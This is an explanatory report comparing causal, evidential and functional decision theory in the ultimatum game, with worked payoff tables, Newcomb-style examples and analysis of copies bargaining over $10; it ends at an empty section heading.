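# The ultimatum game between agents that use causal or functional decision theory

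## What is the ultimatum game, and how do causal and functional decision theory differ?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two players. The proposer names a division of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects it. Each player receives the share the proposer named if the responder accepts, and neither receives anything otherwise. They play once, with no counteroffer. Economists use the game to study how people divide a gain that they get only if they agree. Decision theorists use it because it exposes a disagreement about whether a rational player should weigh only what its answer will cause, or also how its readiness to give that answer shaped the offer.

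In this example, the sum is $10. The proposer offers the responder *q* dollars, where *q* is a whole number from 1 to 9, and would keep the remaining 10 − *q*. Each player cares only about getting as much money as possible, not about the other's welfare or revenge. Standard theory predicts that between two such players, the proposer keeps almost everything.

Any trade in which the two sides have nobody else to deal with has the same structure. *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, one of the inventors of functional decision theory, gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one person who wants to buy a car. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both of them better off, so the sale creates $3,000 of value and the price determines how they split it. Suppose the buyer convinces the seller that he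 will never go above $5,300. That price gives her $300 of the $3,000, the same share as a responder offered $1 out of $10. There is no second buyer whose bid could protect her, so her only alternative is to keep the car.

A real car sale is more complicated than the game, because the buyer may come back with a better price and the seller may care what the neighbours hear about how she bargains. Yudkowsky grants both points and thinks union bargaining fits the game even better, since the union can shut the company down and no rival employer is bidding against the company.

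### Policies and thresholds

A policy specifies what a player does in every situation it might face. The responder's policy has nine answers, one for each possible offer, including the eight that the proposer will not make. If every answer is a plain yes or no, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible policies, and most of them are strange, such as accepting $3 but refusing $7. In most of the useful ones, the responder accepts every offer at or above some threshold and refuses every offer below it. A policy can also include chance, such as accepting $3 half of the time.

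With a threshold of $4, the nine possible offers lead to these payoffs:

| Offer | Responder's answer | Proposer receives | Responder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | reject | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | reject | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | reject | $0 | $0 |
| $4 | accept | $6 | $4 |
| $5 | accept | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | accept | $4 | $6 |
| $7 | accept | $3 | $7 |
| $8 | accept | $2 | $8 |
| $9 | accept | $1 | $9 |

A proposer who knows this policy and only wants money does best by offering exactly $4. A lower offer earns it nothing, and a higher one gives away more than it needs to. But the responder has to carry out the policy after the offer has arrived. If the proposer offers $3 anyway, the policy requires the responder to give up $3, and whether a rational agent can have such a policy depends on the decision theory it follows.

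The proposer has policies too. If it knows nothing about the responder, its policy is a single offer. If it can find out or work out how the responder will answer, its policy is a choice of offer for each responder it might meet.

### Two rules for weighing a choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the usual starting point in philosophy and, mostly without the name, in economics. Functional decision theory (FDT) is its newer rival. Both are versions of expected utility theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write down what they have in common:

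$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, and *U* measures how good each outcome is for the agent. The hooked arrow stands for "if I did this, that would come about". For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent did the act, and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the act with the highest total. The two theories disagree only about the arrow, which determines what else has to change when an agent imagines acting differently.

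An agent that follows CDT changes its act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed:

$$CDT(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid do(ACT = a),\ OBS = x\big)$$

*P* is the agent's set of probabilities, *G* is a graph of what causes what, *V* is the value of the outcome, and *E* is the expected value. The operator *do*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent also takes its observation *x* as given. A responder therefore treats the offer as fixed, since the offer came first and the responder's answer cannot causally affect it.

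An agent that follows FDT starts from another idea of what it is choosing. It treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, a procedure that takes in beliefs and observations and returns a choice. Other things in the world may depend on that same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, yet nobody can sensibly imagine one showing 7336 and the other, in good order, showing something else. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It covers ordinary causation as a special case, and it leaves out mere coincidence: if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would do nothing to the other. The FDT formula moves the intervention from the act to the function:

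$$FDT(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid do(FDT(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model of the world, and it stands for whatever the agent's procedure returns when given these inputs. The FDT agent chooses the output that would be best if the procedure returned it everywhere that anyone runs or models it. For FDT, the graph *G* must include logical connections as well as causal ones. The CDT agent uses the observation *x* to rule out worlds in which it would have seen something else. The FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which output it is choosing, the one for input *x*, and still considers worlds in which it would have received another input.

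Functional decision theory asks an agent to imagine its procedure giving different outputs, but a given procedure on a given input has only one possible output, so all but one of the imagined cases are logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such cases. Their formula also needs a correct graph of the dependencies, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. This gap does little harm when one reliable predictor models one agent, but it is more worrying when two agents model each other.

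FDT is one of a family called logical decision theories. The online encyclopedia Arbital, in its entry *Logical decision theories*, gives their shared principle as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In a draft of the paper, they describe FDT as a generalisation of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and as a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010. Much of the writing on the ultimatum game refers to FDT by the family name, logical decision theory, or LDT.

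One difference inside the family matters a good deal for bargaining. The formula above chooses a single act for the observation at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that the two versions come apart in some problems with several agents. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the policy version as a formula:

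$$Q(s) = \Big(\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{i} U(o_i)\cdot P(\ulcorner Q = \pi \urcorner \triangleright o_i)\Big)(s)$$

*Q* is the agent's algorithm, *s* is what it perceives, and π ranges over policies. The triangle takes the place of the hooked arrow, and the last term is the probability of an outcome given that, as a matter of logic, the algorithm returns policy π. The agent first finds the best policy, then looks up what that policy prescribes for *s*.

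The ultimatum game needs the version of FDT that chooses policies, because the value of each of the responder's nine answers depends on the other eight. Suppose a responder is deciding whether to refuse $2. If it would accept $1, refusing $2 gains it nothing, since a proposer who foresees both answers will offer $1. If it would also refuse $1, refusing $2 may bring a better offer. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists refusing bad bargains in the ultimatum game among the characteristic features of theories that choose policies. From here on, FDT means this version.

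### A choice that somebody has already predicted

The two theories recommend the same action in most situations but differ when someone has predicted what the agent will do. The clearest example is the transparent Newcomb problem, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher devised. An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already decided which. She put the million in if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million and must choose whether to take only box B or both boxes.

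An agent that follows CDT reasons that the money is already there and that nothing it does can remove it. Taking both boxes would give it $1,001,000 and taking only box B would give it $1,000,000, so it takes both. The predictor can predict this reasoning, so she nearly always leaves box B empty for such agents.

An agent that follows FDT compares what would happen if its procedure returned one answer or the other when the agent sees two full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares work through this comparison, assuming that the agent would take the $1,000 from box A if it saw that box B was empty.

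- If the procedure returns "only box B", then 99% of the time the predictor foresees it and the agent collects $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time she gets it wrong, box B is empty, and the agent collects $1,000. The expected value is 990,000 + 10 = $990,010.
- If the procedure returns "both boxes", then 99% of the time box B is empty and the agent collects $1,000. In the remaining 1% she has filled it by mistake and the agent collects $1,001,000. The expected value is 990 + 10,010 = $11,000.

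So the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million. It reasons that if its choice were different, an accurate prediction of that choice would have been different too, but it does not believe that its choice causally affects the past. Critics reject this reasoning. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice here, even though people who take both mostly leave with $1,000 and people who take only one mostly leave with a million.

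The predictor decides whether to fill box B based on what the agent would do *if it saw box B full*, whatever it ends up seeing. Arbital explains why she must. Suppose she instead tried to fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box given what it really sees, and then met an agent that takes both boxes when B is full and only B when B is empty. She would break her rule whether she filled the box or left it empty. Similarly, a proposer who wants to predict a responder has to work out the responder's answer to each offer separately, even though the proposer will never make most of those offers.

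Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a less artificial setting. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he promises to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A man who follows CDT knows that once he is in the city he will see nothing to gain by paying, so he cannot honestly promise, and the driver leaves him there. A man who follows FDT pays and therefore gets the ride. The driver is selfish and wants to be paid, which makes her much more like a proposer than the predictor with the boxes is. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a similar problem in central banking. A central bank gains if markets believe it will not rescue reckless banks, but the markets can foresee that a rescue will look convenient once a large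 bank is failing.

A responder offered $1 is in a similar position to the agent with the boxes if the proposer chose that offer by predicting the decision the responder is now making. A CDT responder treats the offer as it would treat the contents of the box. The amount is already fixed, and $1 is more than nothing, so it accepts. An FDT responder counts two effects of its policy, as Yudkowsky points out. The policy determines whether the responder gets the money offered, and it also helps determine how much the proposer offers. The FDT responder counts the second effect even after it has seen the offer. The best policy then depends on how the proposer reacts to its prediction.

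The likeness is not complete. The full box is good news, and the agent gives up $1,000 to be the sort of agent that gets such news. A $1 offer is bad news, and refusing it makes sense only as part of a policy under which such offers seldom come. For that feature Yudkowsky and Soares have a closer parallel, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts payment. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses even while holding the letter that proves she has made her mistake. With an error rate above one in a thousand, it would pay. An FDT responder who finds an unexpectedly low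 offer in front of it has to reason in the same way, and the proposer's accuracy matters to it just as much. (A low offer is still not a threat. A responder who accepts $1 ends up richer than if the two had never met, and a blackmail victim who pays ends up poorer.)

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the proposer also has a stake in the outcome. It wants the money, has its own policy, and may be as hard to pressure as the responder. This difference causes most of the difficulties discussed later.

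### Prediction, copying and commitment

Discussions of this game often mix up three claims about a player: that its opponent can predict it, that its opponent is a copy of it, and that it has committed itself. Each changes the game in a different way.

A proposer that predicts the responder's threshold can adjust its offer to match, whether the threshold is $4 or $1. The predictor may be a simple program or a person who is good at reading faces, and it may follow a different decision theory from the player it predicts. Prediction may also be one-way. If both players predict each other, each player's policy may depend on the other's, and it is no longer obvious which policy should be treated as coming first.

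Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent notes that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins defect. An FDT agent notes that both twins are carrying out the same reasoning, so the mixed outcomes cannot happen, and it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor has, in effect, a twin of the agent inside her mind. That is right as far as FDT's formula goes, but it can mislead in a bargain, because the predictor uses her model of the agent to pick the reply that suits her, while a copy can only match the agent's choice. In the ultimatum game the copies also have different roles, so they share a policy that specifies both what to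 offer as proposer and what to accept as responder.

A player makes a commitment by doing something before the bargaining that binds it later, such as signing a contract under which it forfeits $20 if it ever accepts less than $4. This changes the player's real payoffs, so the commitment works for a CDT agent as well as for anyone else, provided that the opponent learns of it in time. CDT agents are eager to make commitments. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot the agent if it takes box A. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

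Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT agents as acting the way they would have committed themselves to act, without needing a contract or a gun to hold them to it. That is a fair summary of one agent facing one predictor, but it could wrongly suggest that an FDT agent is permanently committed to whatever would suit it best. One player can make a commitment before the other does, whereas a policy that an agent works out by reasoning isn't made at a particular time and influences only opponents who can work it out too. If both players reason this way, neither has moved first in any ordinary sense.

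Two theories and two roles give four pairings: a CDT proposer with a CDT responder, an FDT proposer with a CDT responder, a CDT proposer with an FDT responder, and an FDT proposer with an FDT responder. Analyses of all four usually assume that each player knows the other's algorithm, that both know this, and that nobody has made a commitment beforehand. The pairing of two FDT agents includes two cases, since the agents may be exact copies, or they may follow the same theory but differ in their other beliefs, including what each regards as its fair share of the $10.

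## What happens when at least one player reasons causally?

### Two CDT players

When both players follow CDT, the proposer keeps $9 and the responder gets $1. The standard derivation uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision in a game and then using the answer to work out the decision before it. Osborne (2004) applies this method to the ultimatum game in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a chapter of his game theory textbook. With whole-dollar offers from $1 to $9, the method takes two steps.

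1. The responder decides last. Whatever offer *q* has arrived, accepting brings it *q* dollars and rejecting brings it nothing. Since *q* is at least $1, the responder accepts, and the same comparison holds for all nine offers. Its threshold is $1.
2. The proposer works this out in advance. The responder will accept anything, so an offer of *q* leaves the proposer with 10 − *q*. That amount is largest when *q* is 1, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9.

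The responder needs to know nothing about the proposer, because it can see the offer, and the proposer's reasons for making it don't change what $1 is worth. The proposer, however, has to know that the responder wants only money, will act on this after any offer, even a strange one, and hasn't bound itself beforehand to refuse. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, summarize the conditions by saying that the players are self-interested and sequentially rational, meaning that each makes its best choice at every point the game could reach.

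This assumption is much weaker than the usual one that both players know each other's algorithms. It also avoids a familiar worry about backward induction in longer games, where a player who has already made one irrational move may well make another. In the ultimatum game the responder moves only once, so an odd offer is evidence only about the proposer.

A CDT responder may refuse a low offer if it cares about something besides money. Osborne sets an exercise in which each player dislikes inequality between the two shares. Suppose the responder values an offer at its own share minus the gap between the shares. An offer of $3 is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, less than the zero it gets by refusing, while an offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The responder refuses $3 and accepts $4, so a proposer who knows this and wants only money offers $4. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the responder follows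 FDT. From here on, both players again want only money.

The $9 to $1 split can leave both players worse off if the responder can affect the size of the sum. In what Osborne calls the holdup game, the responder first decides how much effort to make, with more effort producing a larger sum, and the two then play the ultimatum game over that sum. Suppose that effort costing the responder $3 would raise the sum from $10 to $20. The responder foresees that it will get $1 either way, so it makes no effort, and the proposer gets $9. If the responder made the effort and received $6, it would net $3 and the proposer would get $14. But a CDT proposer has no reason to offer $6 once the responder has made the effort.

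### Many equilibria, one of them subgame-perfect

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The ultimatum game has many such equilibria. Niederle constructs several for a $10 game in her lecture notes, *Game Theory Refresher* (2009), and her method works even for very lopsided splits.

If the proposer offers $9 and the responder's threshold is $9, neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The responder would refuse a lower offer, and the proposer would lose its $1. Refusing the $9 would cost the responder $9, and changing its answer to a lower offer wouldn't affect its payoff, because the proposer isn't making that offer. The same reasoning applies to every amount from $1 to $9, as long as the offer equals the threshold, so each of these divisions is a Nash equilibrium.

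There are 511 equilibria in which the proposer makes a definite offer. Of the responder's 512 yes-or-no policies, 511 accept at least one offer. The proposer's one best reply to each of these is the lowest offer the policy accepts, and a responder who is getting that offer can't do better by changing its policy. The responder gets $1 in 256 of these equilibria, $2 in 128, and so on down to a single equilibrium in which it gets $9. Refusing every offer is never part of an equilibrium here, because the responder would do better to accept whatever the proposer was offering. In Niederle's version the proposer may offer $0, so there is an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder refuses every offer. Both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

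Niederle finds the $9 equilibrium unconvincing. If the proposer offers $4 instead, the responder's policy is to refuse, even though it would do better to accept. Its threat to refuse is therefore not credible, and a proposer who sees this need not give in to it. Subgame perfection generalizes her objection by requiring each player's policy to be a best reply after every possible offer, including those the proposer never makes. The only responder policy that meets this requirement is to accept every offer, which leaves one of the 511 equilibria, in which the proposer offers $1.

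Subgame perfection and CDT both require the responder to choose the better answer to an offer that is already fixed. They differ only in that CDT is a rule for one agent, while subgame perfection is a condition on a pair of policies.

If the proposer may offer $0, the game has a second subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder offered $0 gets nothing either way, so accepting and refusing are both best replies. The proposer offers $0 and keeps all $10 if the responder would accept that, and offers $1 if it would refuse. Niederle derives both equilibria. Chlaß and Miettinen find the same pair in a game over €12, but keep only the one in which the proposer takes everything, because they assume that an indifferent player chooses the more efficient action.

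Osborne lets the proposer offer any amount, however small, and finds that only the equilibrium at $0 remains. If the responder refused $0 but accepted everything above it, the proposer would have no best offer, because the responder would also accept half of any positive offer. These variations change the result by at most a dollar, depending on how an indifferent player breaks a tie, and starting the offers at $1 removes this complication.

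### Why evidential decision theory gives the same answer

CDT's traditional rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent chooses the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had done. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

$$EDT(P, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid OBS = x,\ ACT = a\big)$$

This formula has no *do* operator, so the agent treats its own act as evidence about the world, like any other news. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where box B is closed, an EDT agent takes only box B because this is good evidence that the box is full. One might therefore expect an EDT responder to refuse low offers, because responders who refuse them tend to receive high ones.

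An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) also accepts an offer of $1, because its expected-value formula includes what the agent has observed. Once the responder has seen the offer, accepting has an expected value of $1 and refusing $0. Yudkowsky explains that the responder's answer comes too late to be evidence about how likely a $1 offer was. For the same reason, EDT agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when box B is transparent, and refuse to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker once they have reached the city, as CDT agents do. Two EDT players who know each other's reasoning therefore also split the money $9 to $1.

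Timing matters a good deal to an EDT responder, though. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full. In a similar version of the ultimatum game, an accurate predictor has worked out the responder's threshold and sealed a matching offer in an envelope, and the responder must write down its threshold before opening it. Writing "$9" is strong evidence that the envelope contains $9, so an EDT responder writes "$9" and probably collects $9. A CDT responder writes "$1", because the amount inside is already fixed and a higher threshold could only make it miss out. If the envelope is open from the start, both responders accept whatever they find, so an EDT responder would pay to keep it shut.

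### An FDT proposer and a CDT responder

The split is still $9 to $1 if an FDT proposer replaces the CDT proposer. Yudkowsky describes an FDT proposer that searches for proofs. It first checks whether any offer would provably bring it $10, the best result it can imagine. None would, so it tries $9 next. It can prove that the CDT responder will accept $1, which leaves $9 for itself, so it offers $1.

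An FDT proposer does no better here than a CDT proposer, even though FDT agents get more than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem. One reason is that $9 is already the most that any proposer can get. The other is that the responder does not predict the proposer's choice. It answers after seeing the offer, so the proposer's choice affects the outcome only through cause and effect. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the EDT, CDT and FDT formulas all give the same output in situations like this.

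FDT does not make an agent generous. FDT twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each knows that the other's choice will match its own. A CDT responder's answer does not match the proposer's choice in any comparable way. The responder will accept either $1 or $5, so a proposer who wants money will offer $1.

### A CDT proposer and an FDT responder

When the CDT agent proposes and the FDT agent responds, the split reverses. The proposer keeps $1 and the responder gets $9, provided that the proposer can predict the responder and both know this.

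Yudkowsky's explanation begins with the proposer, which simulates the responder facing each offer from $1 to $9 and finds that the responder refuses everything up to $8 and accepts $9. The proposer may think this policy absurd but can't change it, because the responder's algorithm determines the answer to each offer and the proposer only chooses which offer to make. It would get nothing from the first eight offers and $1 from the ninth, so it offers $9.

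The FDT responder can foresee that the proposer will match whatever threshold the responder sets, as long as the proposer still gains something by doing so. So when the responder compares its policies, it chooses a threshold of $9.

The CDT proposer gives in here for the same reason that a CDT responder accepts $1. Both treat the other player's behaviour as fixed and choose the best option that remains. Arbital's introduction for economists says that a CDT agent sees the FDT agent as a weird object in its environment that it has to appease. The CDT agent would appease any player whose demand for $9 was fixed in the same way.

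This outcome is also one of the 511 Nash equilibria, and Niederle uses it as her example of an empty threat. But an FDT responder would carry out the threat if it had to, and the proposer's simulation shows that it would. Chlaß and Miettinen get a similar reversal between ordinary self-interested players by letting the responder commit to a threshold that the proposer then sees. The FDT responder doesn't need to commit in this way, because the proposer can predict what it will do.

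Simulation can fail if both players rely on it. Suppose the proposer runs the responder's program, and that program runs the proposer's program to find out what it will offer. The simulated proposer then has to run the responder's program again, and neither program ever finishes. Proofs can avoid this problem, because a program can prove something about another program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses this idea for programs that can read each other's source code. It presents programs that cooperate with one another even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent who defects.

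In Yudkowsky's version of the ultimatum game with proofs, the responder looks for a proof that some policy would bring it $10, and then for a proof that some policy would bring it $9. He gives the targets and the policy that the search finds. With the intermediate reasoning filled in, the search goes like this:

1. The responder looks for a policy that leads to $10. The highest possible offer is $9, so it finds none.
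2. It moves down to $9 and takes as a premise that its own algorithm returns the policy "reject any offer below $9".
3. From this premise, it deduces what the proposer will discover: that the responder refuses the offers from $1 to $8 and accepts $9.
4. It knows that the proposer makes whichever offer earns it the most. Only the $9 offer earns the proposer anything, so the proposer will make that one.
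5. The policy accepts $9. The premise therefore implies that the responder gets $9, and the responder adopts the policy.

The proposer can now safely simulate the responder, because the responder's program reasons about the proposer's program but never runs it. The simulation finishes as long as the responder's proof search finishes.

This method has a known weakness. In ordinary logic a false premise implies everything, and the responder will adopt only one of the policies it considers. If it could prove ahead of time that it would not adopt some policy, it could also "prove" that adopting that policy would bring it $10. According to Arbital, the proof formalism has odd edge cases and captures the intended meaning of "if" only some of the time. The $9 result looks fairly safe from this problem, since the argument for it uses only the rules of the game and how the proposer chooses. But the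 argument is informal, and Yudkowsky presents the result as what should happen when such agents meet.

Arbital has another example of an FDT agent taking most of the gains from a CDT agent. The two play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. In each round, both get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, and if only one of them defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The FDT agent's policy is to cooperate in two rounds out of every three as long as the CDT agent always cooperates, and to defect forever if the CDT agent defects even once. The CDT agent goes along with this because it gets $4 every three rounds, compared with $3 if both always defect, while the FDT agent gets $7. As in the ultimatum game, the CDT agent receives barely enough to make agreement worthwhile.

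Arbital also gives a more troubling example, in which each player has an extra button that costs both of them $100. The CDT agent moves first, and the FDT agent's policy is to defect if the CDT agent cooperates and to press the button if it does anything else. The CDT agent predicts this and cooperates, although it knows that the FDT agent will then defect. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who gives up $9 still leaves with a dollar more than it would have had without the game, while the CDT agent here is a victim of extortion. The same reasoning produces both results, so the extortion case is relevant to judging the FDT responder's success in the ultimatum game.

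### How much prediction does the reversal need?

So far, the proposer has known exactly what kind of responder it faced. According to Arbital, a CDT proposer will also offer more than $1 if it thinks there is a "sufficient probability" that the responder follows FDT, but Arbital does not calculate that probability. The two calculations below are original to this report. The first shows when a high threshold benefits the responder, and the second shows when a proposer should meet it.

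Suppose that the proposer recognises the responder's policy with probability *p* and otherwise offers $1. If the responder accepts everything, it gets $1 for certain. If its threshold is $9, it gets $9 when the proposer recognises its policy and nothing when the proposer does not, which makes 9*p* on average. The high threshold is better when

$$9p > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

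So a proposer who recognises the policy only 12% of the time would be accurate enough. A lower threshold requires more accuracy. With a threshold of $2, the responder gets an average of 2*p* dollars, which beats a sure $1 only if *p* is above one half. Whatever the threshold, the responder loses the same $1 when the proposer fails to recognise its policy, so it may as well choose the threshold that gets it the most when the proposer succeeds.

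These figures make the policy look better than it is. At *p* = 0.2, the responder averages $1.80 and the proposer averages $0.20, and in four games out of five neither gets anything. The policy gains the responder 80 cents on average and costs the proposer $8.80. The calculation also assumes that the proposer's chance of recognising the policy does not depend on the threshold, that the proposer recognises the policy either fully or not at all, and that a responder offered $1 will refuse it. An FDT responder meets the last condition because it chooses a whole policy.

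Real proposers often have only a rough idea of who is on the other side, and in that case they have to choose one offer for everybody. Suppose the proposer gives probability *q* to facing a responder with threshold *t*, and otherwise expects a CDT responder who will accept anything. (Here *q* is a probability and no longer the size of the offer.) Only two offers are worth considering. An offer of *t* dollars satisfies both kinds of responder, so the proposer keeps 10 − *t* for certain. An offer of $1 satisfies only the CDT responder, so the proposer expects 9(1 − *q*). Anything in between costs more than $1 and still fails to satisfy the responder with the threshold. The proposer therefore prefers to offer *t* when

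$$10 - t > 9(1 - q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad t < 1 + 9q$$

The table gives the highest whole-dollar threshold that the proposer will meet for several values of *q*.

| Probability *q* that the responder has the threshold | Highest threshold the proposer will meet | Proposer's payoff from meeting it | Proposer's expected payoff from offering $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2 | $8 | $7.20 |
| 0.4 | $4 | $6 | $5.40 |
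| 0.5 | $5 | $5 | $4.50 |
| 0.6 | $6 | $4 | $3.60 |
| 0.8 | $8 | $2 | $1.80 |
| 0.9 | $9 | $1 | $0.90 |

With *q* = 0.5, the highest such threshold is $5, so two selfish players split the money equally without considering fairness. If the proposer thought the threshold more or less likely, the same reasoning would lead to an unequal split. The proposer cannot tell CDT responders apart from the others, so they also receive $5, although they would have accepted $1.

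The two calculations give very different results for a threshold of $9. The responder does better with this threshold than by accepting everything as soon as the proposer has more than a one in nine chance of recognising it. But a proposer who has to make a single offer under uncertainty will offer $9 only if it is more than eight-ninths sure of facing the threshold. A responder can therefore sustain an extreme demand if the proposer can occasionally identify its policy, but only a moderate one if the proposer knows only how common each kind of responder is.

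In the second situation, the responder can also lose by asking for too much. At *q* = 0.5, it gets $5 with a threshold of $5 but nothing with a threshold of $6, because the proposer then offers only $1. A responder who does not know the proposer's *q* should therefore lower its demand. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the responder always gets $4 with a threshold of $4. A threshold of $6 succeeds half of the time, for an average of $3, and a threshold of $5 averages only $2.50. Both players can still lose the money if the responder guesses wrong. Osborne makes a related point about players who dislike inequality, which is that refusals occur only when the proposer does not know exactly how much inequality the responder will tolerate.

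### The three pairings side by side

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer keeps | Responder gets | What the result requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $9 | $1 | The proposer knows that the responder will accept any offer |
| FDT | CDT | $9 | $1 | The proposer knows that the responder will accept any offer |
| CDT | FDT | $1 | $9 | The proposer predicts the responder's policy, and the responder knows that it does |

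The subgame-perfect result assumes that the responder takes the offer as given and judges each answer only by what follows from it. CDT and EDT responders both reason this way, but an FDT responder does not, which makes the $9 split possible. Prediction alone would not be enough, since a proposer that perfectly predicts a CDT responder learns only that it will accept $1. FDT gets the responder more money here only because the offer depends on the proposer's prediction. If the proposer could not predict anything and offered everyone $1, an FDT responder would accept it.

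For the responder's threshold to affect the offer, refusal must also reduce the proposer's payoff. In the impunity game, a variant Osborne describes, the proposer keeps its share even if the responder refuses. A selfish proposer therefore has no reason to care about the threshold, however well it can predict it. It offers the minimum, and an FDT responder accepts.

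## What does an agent do when its opponent is a copy of itself?

Twins in the prisoner's dilemma need only a single choice, but copies in the ultimatum game need a policy with two parts, an offer *x* to make as proposer and a threshold *t* for accepting offers as responder. Both copies have the same pair (*x*, *t*), but the proposer uses only *x* and the responder uses only *t*.

FDT has a stronger theoretical basis in this case than in any other case of the game. Arbital expresses doubt that causal graphs with logical facts added can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places, but two copies are no more complicated than that. If FDT fails to select a split between copies, the lack of a theory of logical dependence is not the reason.

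### Forty-five policies worth $5 each

Suppose that a fair coin decides which copy proposes, and that the algorithm values a policy by what it earns on average over both roles. If *x* is at least *t*, the responder accepts. Each copy then receives 10 − *x* half of the time and *x* the other half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}x = 5$$

The size of an accepted offer doesn't affect the copies' average payoff, because whatever the proposer gives up, the responder receives. If the offer *x* is below the threshold *t*, the responder refuses and both copies get nothing. With whole-dollar offers and thresholds from $1 to $9, there are 81 pairs, of which 36 end in refusal and 45 yield an average of $5 per copy. Copies avoid the 36 but have no reason to prefer any of the 45, so copies that always split the money $9 to $1 do as well on average as copies that always split it equally.

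This tie does the copies no harm. If two strangers each picked one of the 45 pairs, their choices might clash. For example, one might offer $1 when the other's threshold is $5. Copies can't clash this way because both break the tie by the same rule. Even "take the first pair on the list" would work. But the rule must not depend on randomness that the copies don't share. If each copy drew one of the 45 pairs at random, the offer would fall below the other copy's threshold in about one game in six. So FDT predicts that copies will agree, but it doesn't predict which pair they will choose.

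### How risk aversion breaks the tie

So far an extra dollar has been worth the same to a player however much it already had. Suppose instead that the value of a sum is its square root, so that $4 is only twice as good as $1, and $9 only three times as good. The average value of an accepted offer now depends on its size:

| Offer | Value to the proposer | Value to the responder | Average over both roles |
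|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| $3 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| $4 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| $5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Offers from $6 to $9 repeat these averages in reverse order, so the equal split has the highest average. It insures each copy against getting the smaller share. An even chance of $9 or $1 is worth the same to a copy as a sure $4, because the square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, which is the square root of 4. The equal split gives the copy a sure $5. The copies would also choose the equal split under any other utility function where each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If each extra dollar added more, they would choose a very unequal split. For example, if utility were the square of the sum, offers of $1 and $9 would each average 41, and an offer of $5 would average 25.

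Risk aversion is a weak reason for equality when the stakes are small. The table takes the square root of the winnings alone. If an agent already had $10,000 and valued its total wealth by the square root, it would gain only about 0.04 cents from choosing the equal split over the $9 to $1 split. Risk aversion gives copies a reason to offer $5, but it doesn't determine their threshold. With an offer of $5, every threshold from $1 to $5 does equally well, so copies have no reason to refuse $4.

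### When each copy already knows its role

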